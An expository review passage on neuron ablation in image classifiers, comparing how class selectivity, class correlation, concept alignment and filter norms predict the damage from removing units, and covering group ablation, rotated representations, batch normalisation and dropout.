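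Class selectivity is an odd measure for early layers, because a unit that detects vertical edges helps to recognise nearly every class and so has low class selectivity, however much the network's accuracy depends on it. Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units strongly selective for one edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing weakly selective units. A selectivity measure suited to the layer may therefore predict the damage better. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features.

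### Damage to the worst-affected class

Zhou and colleagues compared the measures with two kinds of damage in an AlexNet trained on Places365: the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. Their plots show damage as a negative change in accuracy, so a loss of 23 points appears as −23, and a negative correlation means that removing units with higher scores does more damage. The table reverses the signs and shows how damage changes as each score rises. It also includes the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights.

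| As this score rises | Loss of overall accuracy | Largest loss in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Smaller | Larger |
| Class correlation | Smaller | Larger |
| Concept alignment | Smaller | Larger, but a weaker relation |
| L1 norm of the filter | Larger | Larger |

Zhou and colleagues report that selectivity and class correlation are particularly strongly related to the largest class loss. Barrett and colleagues put the coefficient for selectivity at about −0.22 and call it significant but relatively weak.

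With 256 units, the number in conv5, a correlation of this size would arise by chance less than once in 2,000 trials. But it is too weak to help much in picking out important units. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the more selective of two randomly chosen units does more damage when removed in about 57% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. About five of the 26 most selective units would be among the 26 whose removal does the most damage, compared with two or three by chance.

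Noise in the damage scores probably lowers the measured correlations. If half of the variation in the ranking of units by damage were noise, a measured correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true one of about 0.31, which would still leave most of the variation unexplained.

Depth may also distort these results, because the plots include units from the whole network. If removing early units lowers overall accuracy more, as in the networks of Morcos and colleagues, then any score that rises with depth will correlate with smaller drops in overall accuracy. Computing the correlations separately for each layer would show whether depth distorts the results.

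The correlations also seem to come from a single trained AlexNet, so they could depend on accidents of its training. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) looks for a statistic that would reveal a unit's importance without a functional test, by relating the result of a statistical test on each unit to the drop in accuracy from removing that unit. It repeats the calculation for 20 first-layer units in each of 20 small networks to rule out an effect of the random starting weights.

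### The size of a filter's weights

Of the four scores, only the L1 norm pointed in the expected direction for both kinds of damage. It is also the cheapest to compute, because it needs no images:

‖w_u‖₁ = Σ |w_u|

A filter with the weights −1 and +1 has an L1 norm of 2. Doubling its weights doubles both the norm and the filter's output before the bias, so the norm reflects how large a signal the unit can send, which the other three measures leave out. This may be why it predicts overall damage. It doesn't show what the unit responds to or which class its removal will harm, so it can't replace the other measures as a description of the unit.

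The L1 norm also has problems of scale. Doubling a filter's weights and bias while halving the next layer's weights on its output doubles the unit's norm, but changes neither the network's output nor the unit's importance. The norm can therefore predict damage only to the extent that training keeps incoming and outgoing weights in rough proportion. Batch normalisation further weakens the link between norm and importance because it cancels the size of the weights. The AlexNet in this comparison had no batch normalisation, which may have favoured the norm. Filters in different layers also have different numbers of weights, so comparisons are safest within one layer.

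Morcos and colleagues used the L1 norm as an indirect check on selectivity. Research on pruning (shrinking networks by deleting parts of them) had found that the norm predicts the harm from removing a filter. They reasoned that if selectivity were also a good predictor, it would correlate with the norm. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network.

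This check is weaker than it looks, because two measures can each predict damage fairly well for different reasons. Both can have a correlation of 0.7 with damage and still have a correlation of zero with each other. The check would count strongly against selectivity only if we expected selectivity to predict damage almost perfectly. Both convolutional networks also used batch normalisation, which makes the norm a less reliable measure.

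A study of individual weights gives another reason for caution about size. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked every weight in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet by absolute value, and again by the accuracy lost when they set that weight to zero. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

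Large weights still mattered as a group. Some ways of disturbing the largest tenth of weights reduced accuracy by 45–80%, compared with 3–7% for randomly chosen weights. However, about a third of the large weights had minimal effect. Since a filter contains hundreds or thousands of weights, these results don't show how well its L1 norm predicts the damage from removing it.

### How both results can be true

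Zhou and colleagues describe their results as compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. The example below shows why, using four imaginary units in a network with 365 classes.

| Selectivity | Effect of removing the unit | Largest class loss | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 class loses 30 points | 30 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 3 classes lose 15 points each | 15 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 40 classes lose 4 points each | 4 | 0.44 |
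| 0.30 | 150 classes lose 2 points each | 2 | 0.82 |

Selectivity has a rank correlation of +1 with the largest class loss and −1 with the overall loss. On the same data, selectivity can therefore look like a good guide to the damage by the first standard and a bad one by the second.

Neither standard is neutral, because the overall loss favours units that help many classes a little, while the largest class loss favours units whose effect falls on one class, even when the total effect is the same. If removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 60 points, and removing another lowers accuracy on 60 classes by one point each, the total damage is equal, but the largest class loss is 60 times as high for the first unit. A selective unit is active on few classes, so the damage from removing it will tend to be concentrated. Part of the relation between selectivity and the largest class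 loss may therefore reflect where the damage falls rather than how much there is. Counting the images that go from correctly to incorrectly classified would be a more neutral test.

Averaging over classes also hides less of the damage to a single class when a network has few classes. A 30-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.08 points if there are 365 classes, but by 3 points if there are ten. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so damage to a single class should have been visible in the overall results of Morcos and colleagues. They found that removing selective units did no more harm in these networks, which needs another explanation. Two possible explanations are duplicate units and gains in other classes, which Leavitt and Morcos point out can leave overall accuracy unchanged when one class suffers. The bed unit isn't an example of such offsetting gains, because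 removing it probably lowered accuracy in the other classes too, on balance.

Morcos and colleagues did not report damage class by class, and Zhou and colleagues tested different networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18. So it is still unknown whether the most selective units in the CIFAR-10 network matter to particular classes.

The groups differ most over what the results mean for research. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may harm performance, and that explaining networks through such units may be misleading. A correlation near zero between selectivity and damage doesn't support the claim of harm. It suggests that removing a selective unit does no more damage than average, whereas removing a harmful unit from a trained network would improve its results. Part of Morcos and colleagues' case is that batch normalisation lowered selectivity and made networks more robust to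 ablation, but batch normalisation also changes much else.

Some highly selective units are crucial for recognising specific classes, as the bed and waterfall units show, but a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with many others not being crucial. Zhou and colleagues therefore overstate in the opposite direction when they describe highly selective units in general as crucial. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that redundancy across units makes it difficult to draw conclusions about a network from single neurons. It also suggests that focusing on class selectivity may be misleading, but bases this on experiments that changed how networks were trained.

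### Predicting which class suffers most

A measure that poorly predicts the amount of damage could still predict which class will lose the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested this with five AlexNets trained on Places365 from different random starting weights. For each of the 256 units in conv5, they found the class that lost the most accuracy when they removed the unit. They then trained a logistic regression on the units of three networks to predict that class from a unit's scores, and tested it on the units of the other two.

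The classifier received all of a unit's scores on a measure, which is 365 values for class selectivity or class correlation and about 1,200 for concept alignment. The last column of the table converts the published percentages into numbers of units, out of the 512 in the two test networks.

| Measure | Correct predictions | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Concept alignment | 38.67% | 198 |
| Class correlation | 38.28% | 196 |
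| Class selectivity | 38.08% | 195 |
| Average of the three predictions | 39.06% | 200 |

Zhou and colleagues note that concept alignment did best, and explain that the classifier can learn how much each concept matters for each class, such as beds for youth hostels. The explanation is sensible, but concept alignment led class correlation by only two units and class selectivity by three. The sampling error of a 38% success rate on 512 units is about two percentage points, or 11 units, so the test gives no reason to prefer one measure to another.

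All three measures did far better than random guessing among 365 classes, which would be right for one or two units. A fairer baseline would ignore the unit and always predict the class that is most often the worst affected. If youth hostels were the worst-affected class for a tenth of all units, always predicting youth hostels would be right 10% of the time. The paper gives no such baseline, so part of the 38% could come from favoring classes that are easily damaged whichever unit is removed.

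Other features of the test make it harder than it looks. The three training networks supply 768 examples, only about two per class. If the worst-affected classes were spread evenly, the right answer for about 12% of the test units would never appear in the training examples. When removing a unit does little damage, the worst-affected class is a matter of chance, which no measure could predict. An answer of "bedroom" also counts as wrong if youth hostels lost slightly more, although the two classes look alike. Given these difficulties, 38% is a respectable result, provided that the missing baseline is low.

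The classifier could learn to name a class other than the one a unit prefers, so the 38% figure is not the share of cases in which the preferred class suffers most. Leavitt and Morcos observe that the damaged class in these experiments was not always the one for which the unit was selective. One would expect this if classes differ in how much other evidence the network has for them. A bedroom photograph often contains a lamp and a side table, which other units can detect, while a dormitory in a youth hostel may contain little besides beds. Removing a bed unit could then hurt recognition of youth hostels more, even if the unit responded equally to both classes.

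### Concept units and the number of classes they serve

In the AlexNet, concept alignment was less strongly related to the largest class loss than the other two measures were. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that units aligned with concepts spread their contribution over many classes. For example, a snow detector could help the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and ice rinks without being vital to any of them.

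Bau and colleagues later found a pattern in their VGG-16 that fits this idea. For each of the 365 scene classes, they listed the four units of conv5_3 whose individual removal most reduced balanced accuracy on that class. With 1,460 places on the lists and 512 units, a unit appears on just under three lists on average. Units on many lists matched visual concepts better, as measured by IoU, than units on one list or none.

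This result makes concept alignment look more useful than the AlexNet correlations did, but for a different purpose. It suggests that a unit with a clear label is likely to help the network recognize several classes. The count doesn't measure how much those classes depend on the unit, because every class has four top units, even if removing any of them would lower its accuracy by less than a point.

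The AlexNet results seem to conflict with this finding. Removing units with higher concept alignment did less overall damage there, but removing units that serve many classes should do more. The conflict may not be real, because the AlexNet plots combine layers, while Bau and colleagues compared units within one layer. Early units tend to have lower concept scores, and removing them may do more overall damage. A unit can also appear on many lists even if removing it causes only a small loss for each class. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, but a plot of IoU against overall damage within conv5_3 would help to test whether the conflict is real.

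How often a concept occurs could also explain part of the pattern. A concept that occurs in many kinds of scene usually covers more pixels than a rare one, which can raise the IoU of a unit matched to it, and it also helps the network recognise more classes. A unit's IoU could therefore rise with the number of classes that rely on the unit, even if the quality of the match makes no difference.

### Selective units in other kinds of network

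The correlation of 0.22 in the scene network is fairly close to the 0.29 that Lado and Dobs found in their network for faces and objects. Two 2026 studies outside scene recognition compared selective units with other units of the same network, in transformers that process radar images and sound.

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026), the radar study, restored the activity of units instead of removing it. It examined a model that fills in hidden patches of a radar image and does so less well when the image contains speckle, a grainy noise. The researchers found 36 units that responded selectively to speckle while parts of the image were hidden. They gave the model a noisy image but set these units to the values they had on the clean version. The reconstruction became slightly worse, though it should have improved if these units were responsible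 for the harm. The recovery was −2.5%, on a scale where 100% means that restoring the units undid all the damage from the noise.

Singh and Krishna chose another set of 64 units by attribution, all in the first fully connected layer of the model's encoder, and these recovered 44.1%. Attribution multiplies the difference between a unit's clean and noisy activations by the rate at which the reconstruction score changes with the unit's activation. Unlike selectivity, this rate indicates whether later layers use the unit. When the researchers chose equal numbers of units from deeper layers by each method, those chosen by attribution recovered 18.8% and those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1%.

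Activations from a different clean scene, scaled to change the layer's output by the same amount, made the reconstruction worse, so the size of the change alone does not explain the gain. When the researchers restored the 64 other units but held the selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5% of the gain remained. In this model, the units that respond most to the noise therefore contribute little to its effect on the output.

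The result doesn't carry over directly to bed units, because it concerns selectivity for noise rather than for a class, in a network that fills in radar images rather than classifying them. But the same method could be used on a scene network, by multiplying each unit's activation by the rate at which the score for "bedroom" changes with it. The product estimates how much the unit contributes to that score, and computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass per image and class. It would still miss duplicate units that could take over from the removed one.

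Class selectivity predicted damage better in the sound study. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) looked for class-specific units in an audio model trained on unlabelled recordings. They counted how often each unit was active on each class of sound and selected units that were active mostly on a few classes. In recordings of acted emotions, 22 of the model's 36,864 units were specific to both anger and happiness. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. Removing 22 random units had smaller and more scattered effects.

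The same test gave less clear results on music. Kawamura and colleagues removed 26 units specific to both classical music and jazz, two genres that the intact model classified perfectly. The effect they report is an improvement on country and pop, which they attribute to the intact model having relied too heavily on these units. Removing random units changed nothing, so the selective units clearly influenced the model's answers, but anyone measuring only losses in the preferred classes could have missed this. When a model classifies every recording in a class correctly, the right answer may score so far above the others that losing some of the evidence doesn't change the classification.

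## Removing groups of units

Removing units one at a time can understate how much a network relies on them, because a network with several pieces of evidence for an answer can lose one and still be right. Duplicate units are the extreme case: in the small bedroom network used to explain class correlation, removing either of the two duplicates left accuracy at 100%, but removing both reduced it to zero.

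### Units that cover for one another

One can look for such pairs by removing two units together and comparing the damage with the sum of their separate effects. If d_k(u, v) is the drop in accuracy on class k when both units are gone, the excess damage is

d_k(u, v) − d_k(u) − d_k(v)

For the duplicates, this is 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 points.

Two units can show a positive excess even if they carry different information. Suppose "bedroom" is 3 points ahead of the next class on some photograph, and a bed unit and a lamp unit contribute 2 points each. Removing either unit leaves "bedroom" 1 point ahead, and removing both puts it 1 point behind. The units detect different objects, but either one is enough to keep "bedroom" ahead. Calling them redundant in the strict sense would also require showing that they respond to the same images.

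In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Richard Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two single removals added together. With one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes only when both units were missing.

Units in larger groups can also be redundant. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six units of a language model that help it handle "an" before a vowel. The experiment first removed nearly all other units of the same kind from the six layers involved, then removed the six in every combination. It measured the change in the model's output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.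 Each of the six was replaceable, including the one that worked best alone, since removing any one left an average divergence of only 0.06 to 0.07. Other groups in the study were redundant to different degrees.

Retraining can make a network look more redundant than it was. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one layer of VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-16, and retrained the network. A single pass through the training images brought its top-five accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five the network rates most probable) to within 1 percentage point of the original. After several rounds of removal and retraining, with about 80% of the layer's filters gone, accuracy recovered to within 4 points. The remaining filters had learned to compensate for the missing ones, so the recovery doesn't show that the removed filters were redundant in the original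 network.

### Cumulative and greedy ablation

Testing every pair of units takes a lot of computation, and testing every larger group is infeasible, since conv5 of AlexNet has about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ different sets of ten units. Researchers use two shortcuts. In cumulative ablation, they rank the units once, remove them in that order without restoring any, and measure accuracy as they go. In greedy ablation, they test all the remaining units at every step and remove the one that lowers accuracy most when ablated. Finding ten units this way takes 256 + 255 + … + 247 = 2,515 runs per class.

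Greedy ablation can still miss redundant units. If two units are duplicates, removing only one does nothing, so the search passes over both until every other choice is equally harmless. Another set of the same size could therefore do more damage than the one the search finds.

For each scene class, Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search to find the units in conv5 of their AlexNet whose removal most lowered accuracy on that class. On average, removing five of these units lowered class accuracy by about 28 points, from 50.6% to about 23%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 points, to about 10% at most. Removing random sets of units had a negligible effect.

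Some of that loss may come from the search itself. Zhou and colleagues don't mention using separate images to choose the units and to measure the damage. Suppose removing any unit did no real harm, but each removal changed 1% of a class's 200 images from right to wrong and another 1% from wrong to right. The worst of 256 units would then appear to lower accuracy by nearly 3 points by chance, and five such choices could add up to about 14. The random sets don't control for this, because nobody chose them for their effect on these images. Fourteen points is probably too high, since different removals would tend to affect the same borderline images, but the loss on new images is likely to be somewhat below 28.

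### The ski resort experiment

Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by using training images to rank the 512 units in conv5_3 of their VGG-16 separately for each class, then using validation images to measure the effect of removing groups of units. Their main example is the class "ski resort".

Their figures are balanced accuracies. A balanced accuracy of B% means that the percentage of ski resorts the network recognises is

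h = 2B − 100 + f

where f is the percentage of other photographs that it wrongly calls ski resorts.

In the intact network, f should be tiny. The network misclassifies 46.7% of all images, and each error is a false alarm for one class, so the average f is 46.7/364 = 0.13%. The table assumes that f is zero and that the network's answer is its most probable class.

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy on ski resorts | Approximate share of ski resorts recognised | Accuracy over all classes |
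|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 63% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | 28% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 7% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | at least 55% | 2.1% |

Before 4% of the layer's units were removed, the network recognised most ski resorts; afterwards it recognised hardly any. Accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.7 points, of which ski resorts account for about 0.15. The other 364 classes lost about 200 points in total, or roughly half a point each on average, which is unsurprising because the removed units include detectors for snow and trees.

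Ski resorts are a typical case. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, which means the network recognised about 6% of that class's images. Bau and colleagues chose the units using different images from those used to measure accuracy, so chance in the selection can't explain the drop. This also makes the similar result in AlexNet more believable.

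Keeping only the 20 most important units and removing the other 492 lowered balanced accuracy by 3.7 points for ski resorts and by 3.6 points on average. These small drops may not mean that 20 units are nearly enough to recognise a class, because the damaged network classified only 2.1% of all images correctly. It misclassified nearly 36,000 photographs, and the published figures don't show how many of them it labelled as ski resorts, so it is no longer safe to assume that f is close to zero.

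A balanced accuracy of 77.7% means only that the hit rate h exceeds the false-alarm rate f by 55.4 points. The network may have recognised 55% of ski resorts with no false alarms, or all of them while also labelling 45% of other photographs "ski resort". In either case, the 20 units clearly help to separate ski resorts from other places. However, removing the other 492 units also removed much of the evidence for other classes, which made "ski resort" a more likely answer. The result shows that the 20 units are enough for a rough yes-or-no decision about ski resorts, but it is much weaker evidence that they are enough to pick out ski resorts from 365 kinds of scene.

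### Ranking across layers and within a layer

Both experiments chose units by how much damage removing them caused. They show that recognising a class depends on a small group of units, but they don't test whether class selectivity, class correlation or concept alignment would have found that group. *NeurFlow* (2025) doesn't test this either, because it doesn't use any of the three measures to choose its "core concept neurons". Masking these neurons in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to almost zero, while masking random units had little effect.

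To test a measure as a substitute for ablation, one has to rank the units by that measure and then remove them in order. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, did this for fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They treated each unit as either on or off, and used mutual information and a measure they call KL selectivity:

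max_k Σ_t p(t | k) · log₂ [ p(t | k) / p(t) ]

Here t is the unit's state and k is the class. The measure is high if the unit behaves very differently on one class than on images in general. Of the three imaginary units used to explain class selectivity, the perfect detector (A) scores 8.5 bits, the unit for ten classes (B) scores 5.2, and the unit that is silent on 95% of its class (C) scores 0.36. The ordinary index gives A and C the same score, so results for KL selectivity may make the index look better than it is.

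When Amjad and colleagues ranked the units of all layers together, neither measure reliably predicted which units could be removed with the least harm. In the digit networks, removing the units with the least mutual information did more harm than removing random ones. The difference was small in some networks and severe in those trained with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity did slightly less harm than random removal in the digit networks, but not in the clothing networks.

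Within a single layer of a network with ReLUs, removing the units ranked highest by either measure usually did more damage than removing random ones, and removing the lowest-ranked usually did less. Exceptions included the second layer of the clothing networks, where removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity did more harm than random removal. The relation between rank and damage was also weak in networks with batch normalisation.

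Pooling units from different layers can even reverse a perfect correlation, an effect called Simpson's paradox. In the earlier example of two imaginary layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. If damage instead rose in step with selectivity, from 5 to 8 in the early layer and from 1 to 4 in the late one, the rank correlation would be +1 within each layer but −0.52 over all eight units.

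Cumulative ablation makes the problem worse. In the digit networks trained with dropout, most units in the first hidden layer had less mutual information than any unit in the second. Removing units across the whole network in order from lowest to highest therefore removes almost all of the first layer before any of the second. Once the first layer is gone, no information about the image reaches the later layers, however good the remaining units are.

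The CIFAR-10 networks also showed redundancy directly. In the fourth hidden layer, which has 500 units, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network could no longer classify images, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. A unit in this group can carry a lot of information about the class and still be dispensable, which is why Leavitt and Morcos take the study as a sign that redundancy makes the effect of removing a single unit hard to interpret.

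Amjad and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which units are informative only together. Suppose an image shows a bedroom exactly when one of two units is on and the other is off, and all four combinations of on and off are equally common. Each unit is on for half of the bedrooms and half of the other images, so its class selectivity and class correlation are zero. Removing either one would still reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

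### Groups chosen by selectivity

Amjad and colleagues did not test convolutional networks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, by Omkar Ranadive and colleagues, reports such a test, using the ordinary selectivity index in ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The convolutional layers of these networks form four successive modules. In each module, the researchers removed units either from most to least selective or in random order. Removing the most selective units first reduced overall accuracy less than random removal in the first three modules, but more in the last.

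Each module contains several layers, so the ranking within a module still mixes units from different layers. In the third module, later layers were more selective, so the ranking would have removed more of their units first. If those layers matter less, this could explain why removing selective units did so little harm. It can't explain the result for the first module, where earlier layers were more selective. The result for the last module is the most relevant to scene networks, because the object detectors Bau and colleagues found were mostly in the last convolutional layers.

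Even within one layer, selectivity isn't always a good guide to how much damage removing a unit will do. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed units one at a time from fc6, the first fully connected layer, in networks trained on ImageNet. Removing more selective units tended to do less damage, with a rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss of −0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in VGG-19. Removing some selective AlexNet units improved the overall result but still tended to hurt the class each unit preferred. With 1,000 classes, a small gain in the others can outweigh that harm, whereas Amjad's networks had only ten classes.

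Removing single units had suggested that a network might do better with only unselective units, so Kanda and colleagues removed many units at once and varied the mix of selective and unselective units. Top-five accuracy was highest when both kinds remained, so a unit that seems dispensable in the full layer can be useful in a smaller one. The labels are relative, because "selective" meant above the layer's median selectivity, which was 0.90 in AlexNet's fc6.

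These experiments measured performance over all classes. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation*, instead ranked the units of a VGG-16's last convolutional layer separately for each ImageNet class. They removed the lowest-ranked units first and averaged the resulting balanced accuracy over 1,000 classes.

| Ranking | Balanced accuracy |
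|---|---|
| Intact network | 75.9% |
| Class selectivity | 91.7% |
| Total activation of the unit | 92.8% |
| Feature entropy | 94.5% |

Feature entropy is Zhao and Zhang's own measure of how much the spatial pattern in a unit's feature map varies between images of a class. Accuracy rose under every ranking, probably in part because removing units weakened rival classes, as in the ski resort experiment. False alarms remain possible here too, because a balanced accuracy of 91.7% is compatible with wrongly assigning up to 17% of other images to the class.

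Their selectivity score also can't be exactly the index defined earlier. In a ResNet, it fell from 0.47 to 0.24 when they halved the filter values, although the index doesn't change when a unit's output is halved. The score seems to depend partly on the size of the activations. This may have helped it here, since total activation alone did slightly better.

Removing the highest-ranked units more closely matches the ski resort experiment, and Zhao and Zhang did this for one class, partridges. When they ranked units by feature entropy, accuracy fell to zero after they removed about 38 of the 512 units. Accuracy fell more slowly when they ranked units by class selectivity.

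Two studies removed units selective for a broad category such as faces. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports a correlation of −0.61 between how strongly images activated the removed face units and the change in recognition, so stronger activation went with a larger loss. The correlation was still −0.54 when only the top 1% of face units in each layer were removed. These correlations are stronger than the 0.22 for single units in the scene network, but they are not comparable with it, because they concern which images are most affected by removing a chosen group, while the 0.22 concerns which units do the most damage when removed.

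*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tests groups of units in a model that places units with similar preferences near each other. Suppressing the 10% of vision encoder units most selective for faces impaired face recognition. The study also suppressed units selective for bodies, scenes and objects, and concludes that face recognition depends on the face cluster rather than on selective units in general.

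### Groups chosen by correlation or concept alignment

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* reports the nearest test of class correlation, an experiment on an image transformer. The experiment removed the most prominent channels of the activity pattern that correlated best with a class. In the deeper half of the network, this hurt the other class more than the target class. If the measure identified the units a class relies on, the target class should have been hurt more. Individual comparisons are noisy because there were only ten images per class, and the experiment ranked patterns of many channels by correlation, not individual channels.

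Bau and colleagues tested concept alignment in a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked the units of one layer by IoU with trees and removed the top 20, which reduced the area of trees in 10,000 generated pictures by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. Ranking by concept alignment therefore identified units that the network uses to draw trees. In a scene classifier, the damage from removing tree units would also depend on how much the network relies on trees to recognise each class. A forest photograph may contain enough other evidence for the network to recognise it without those units.

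## Rotating the representation and changing the training

Removing the bed unit shows that one trained AlexNet depends on it, but not that a network needs a bed unit to recognise bedrooms. Leavitt and Morcos raise this as a general objection to ablation, which removes a unit from a network whose other weights were learned while the unit was present. To test whether a network needs such a unit, researchers must change the units, either by mixing them in a trained network or by training the network differently.

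### Mixing units without changing the answers

At each image position, conv5 of AlexNet outputs 256 numbers, one per unit. Together they form a vector a in a space with 256 axes, where each axis stands for one unit. An orthogonal matrix Q rotates this space:

r = Qa

Each number in r is a weighted sum of all 256 activations. The transpose of Q reverses the rotation exactly, so applying it before the next layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

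Suppose a bed unit outputs 4 and a lamp unit outputs 2 on a bedroom photograph. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees replaces these outputs with (4 + 2)/√2 = 4.24 and (2 − 4)/√2 = −1.41. The first is high when the picture contains a bed, a lamp or both, and the second measures the difference between the two original outputs. Neither is a bed detector, but the bed unit's activation can still be recovered from them as (4.24 + 1.41)/√2 = 4.

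In the paper that introduced network dissection, Bau and colleagues used random rotations to decide between two explanations for interpretable units. The first, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues had argued for in 2013, is that most directions in the representation space match some concept, so single units deserve no special attention. The second is that training lines concepts up with the axes, in which case a rotation should destroy the match.

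In an AlexNet trained on Places205, conv5 detected 80% fewer distinct concepts after the rotation. The number fell further as the rotation grew from partial to full. Since the rotated network classifies exactly as well as the original, Bau and colleagues conclude that a network can classify well without interpretable units.

The result shows that units match concepts better than an average direction does. In 256 dimensions, a random direction typically gives each unit a weight of about 0.06, so the experiment compares single units with mixtures of many units. A direction that combined three particular units might match "bed" better than any single unit does, but a random rotation would almost never produce it.

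### Removing a mixed direction

Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. If q is the row of Q for that coordinate, the next layer receives

a′ = a − (q · a)q

In the example with two units, removing the first mixed direction subtracts 3 from each unit, turning (4, 2) into (1, −1). In conv5, the same operation slightly changes nearly all 256 units.

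Removing single units lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing random directions did, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last group of layers in ResNet-18. Removing units also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that the paper's graphs magnify the scale 1,000 times to show it.

Rotation preserves length, so the squared changes in the activations from removing each direction in turn add up to the same total as those from removing each unit in turn. The comparison is fair in that respect, and units don't cause more class damage simply because removing them changes the activations more on average.

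However, the changes fall on different photographs. A bed unit is active mainly on pictures of beds, while a mixture of 256 units is active on almost everything. Removing the bed unit changes a few photographs' activations by a large amount, which may be enough to change the network's answers for them. Removing the mixture spreads the same total change over almost all photographs, so it may alter very few answers. This concentration could therefore explain part of the difference.

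A stricter test would remove directions that are as selective as the units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* proposes one for features such as curves, comparing the loss from removing single units that respond to curves with the loss from removing a combination of units that responds to them. A larger loss from the combination would suggest that the network relies more on information spread across units.

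### Why a ReLU makes the axes special

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace the special status of units to the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. They ask which invertible linear changes A to the inputs of a ReLU have an equivalent linear change B to its outputs:

ReLU(Ax) = B · ReLU(x) for every x

Only reordering the units, multiplying each unit by a positive number, or combining the two satisfies this condition. Most rotations don't. For example, the inputs (3, −2) and (3, −5) both give (3, 0) after the ReLU. If they are first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, the ReLU gives (0.71, 0) and (0, 0), and no matrix B can turn (3, 0) into both of these outputs.

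Later layers therefore can't compensate for a rotation of the units before a ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues tested this in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed one layer before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). After retraining, random rotations had reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings with rescaling. The rotations of Bau's and Zhou's groups avoid this problem because they act on activations after the ReLU.

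If the ReLU makes the axes special, then without it single units should be no more interpretable than mixtures of units. Godfrey and colleagues applied network dissection to three networks trained on ImageNet. In a normal ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, rotation did not change the number. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also lacks this ReLU, rotation increased it. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation than the normal ResNet-50.

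Three networks are a small sample, and the experiment counted labels rather than measuring damage from ablation. Still, the results are a good reason to study single units in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ordinary ResNets, and a reason not to assume that studying single units suits every convolutional network.

### Batch normalisation

Changing the training can alter units more deeply than rotating the representation, because the network learns different weights. For example, when Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer of their AlexNet, accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of interpretable units fell sharply. Random variation in the starting weights probably doesn't explain the fall, because three networks that differed only in those weights had similar numbers of detectors.

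Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training, but this explanation is untested. Batch normalisation can't remove the special status of the axes altogether, since the ordinary ResNet-50 uses it and still lost interpretable units under rotation.

Zhou and colleagues found that removing a single unit did less harm to the worst-affected class in an AlexNet with batch normalisation than in one without it. This held across all layers, although the two networks were about equally accurate. Together with the lower selectivity and higher mutual information that Morcos and colleagues found, this suggests that with batch normalisation each unit contributes to more classes and each class relies on more units.

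### Dropout

In the standard AlexNet, dropout applies only to the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. Zhou and colleagues also applied it to conv5, where it switched off half of the units in each training batch. The network was 2 points less accurate. The max class accuracy drop became much smaller for every conv5 unit, and the layer had far fewer interpretable units. Removing single units in conv4 did more damage than before, so the network's dependence on particular units had partly moved to the layer below.

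A network can compensate for dropout by copying information across units. If only one unit carries the evidence for beds, half of the training batches lack it, but if five units carry it, only about 3% do.

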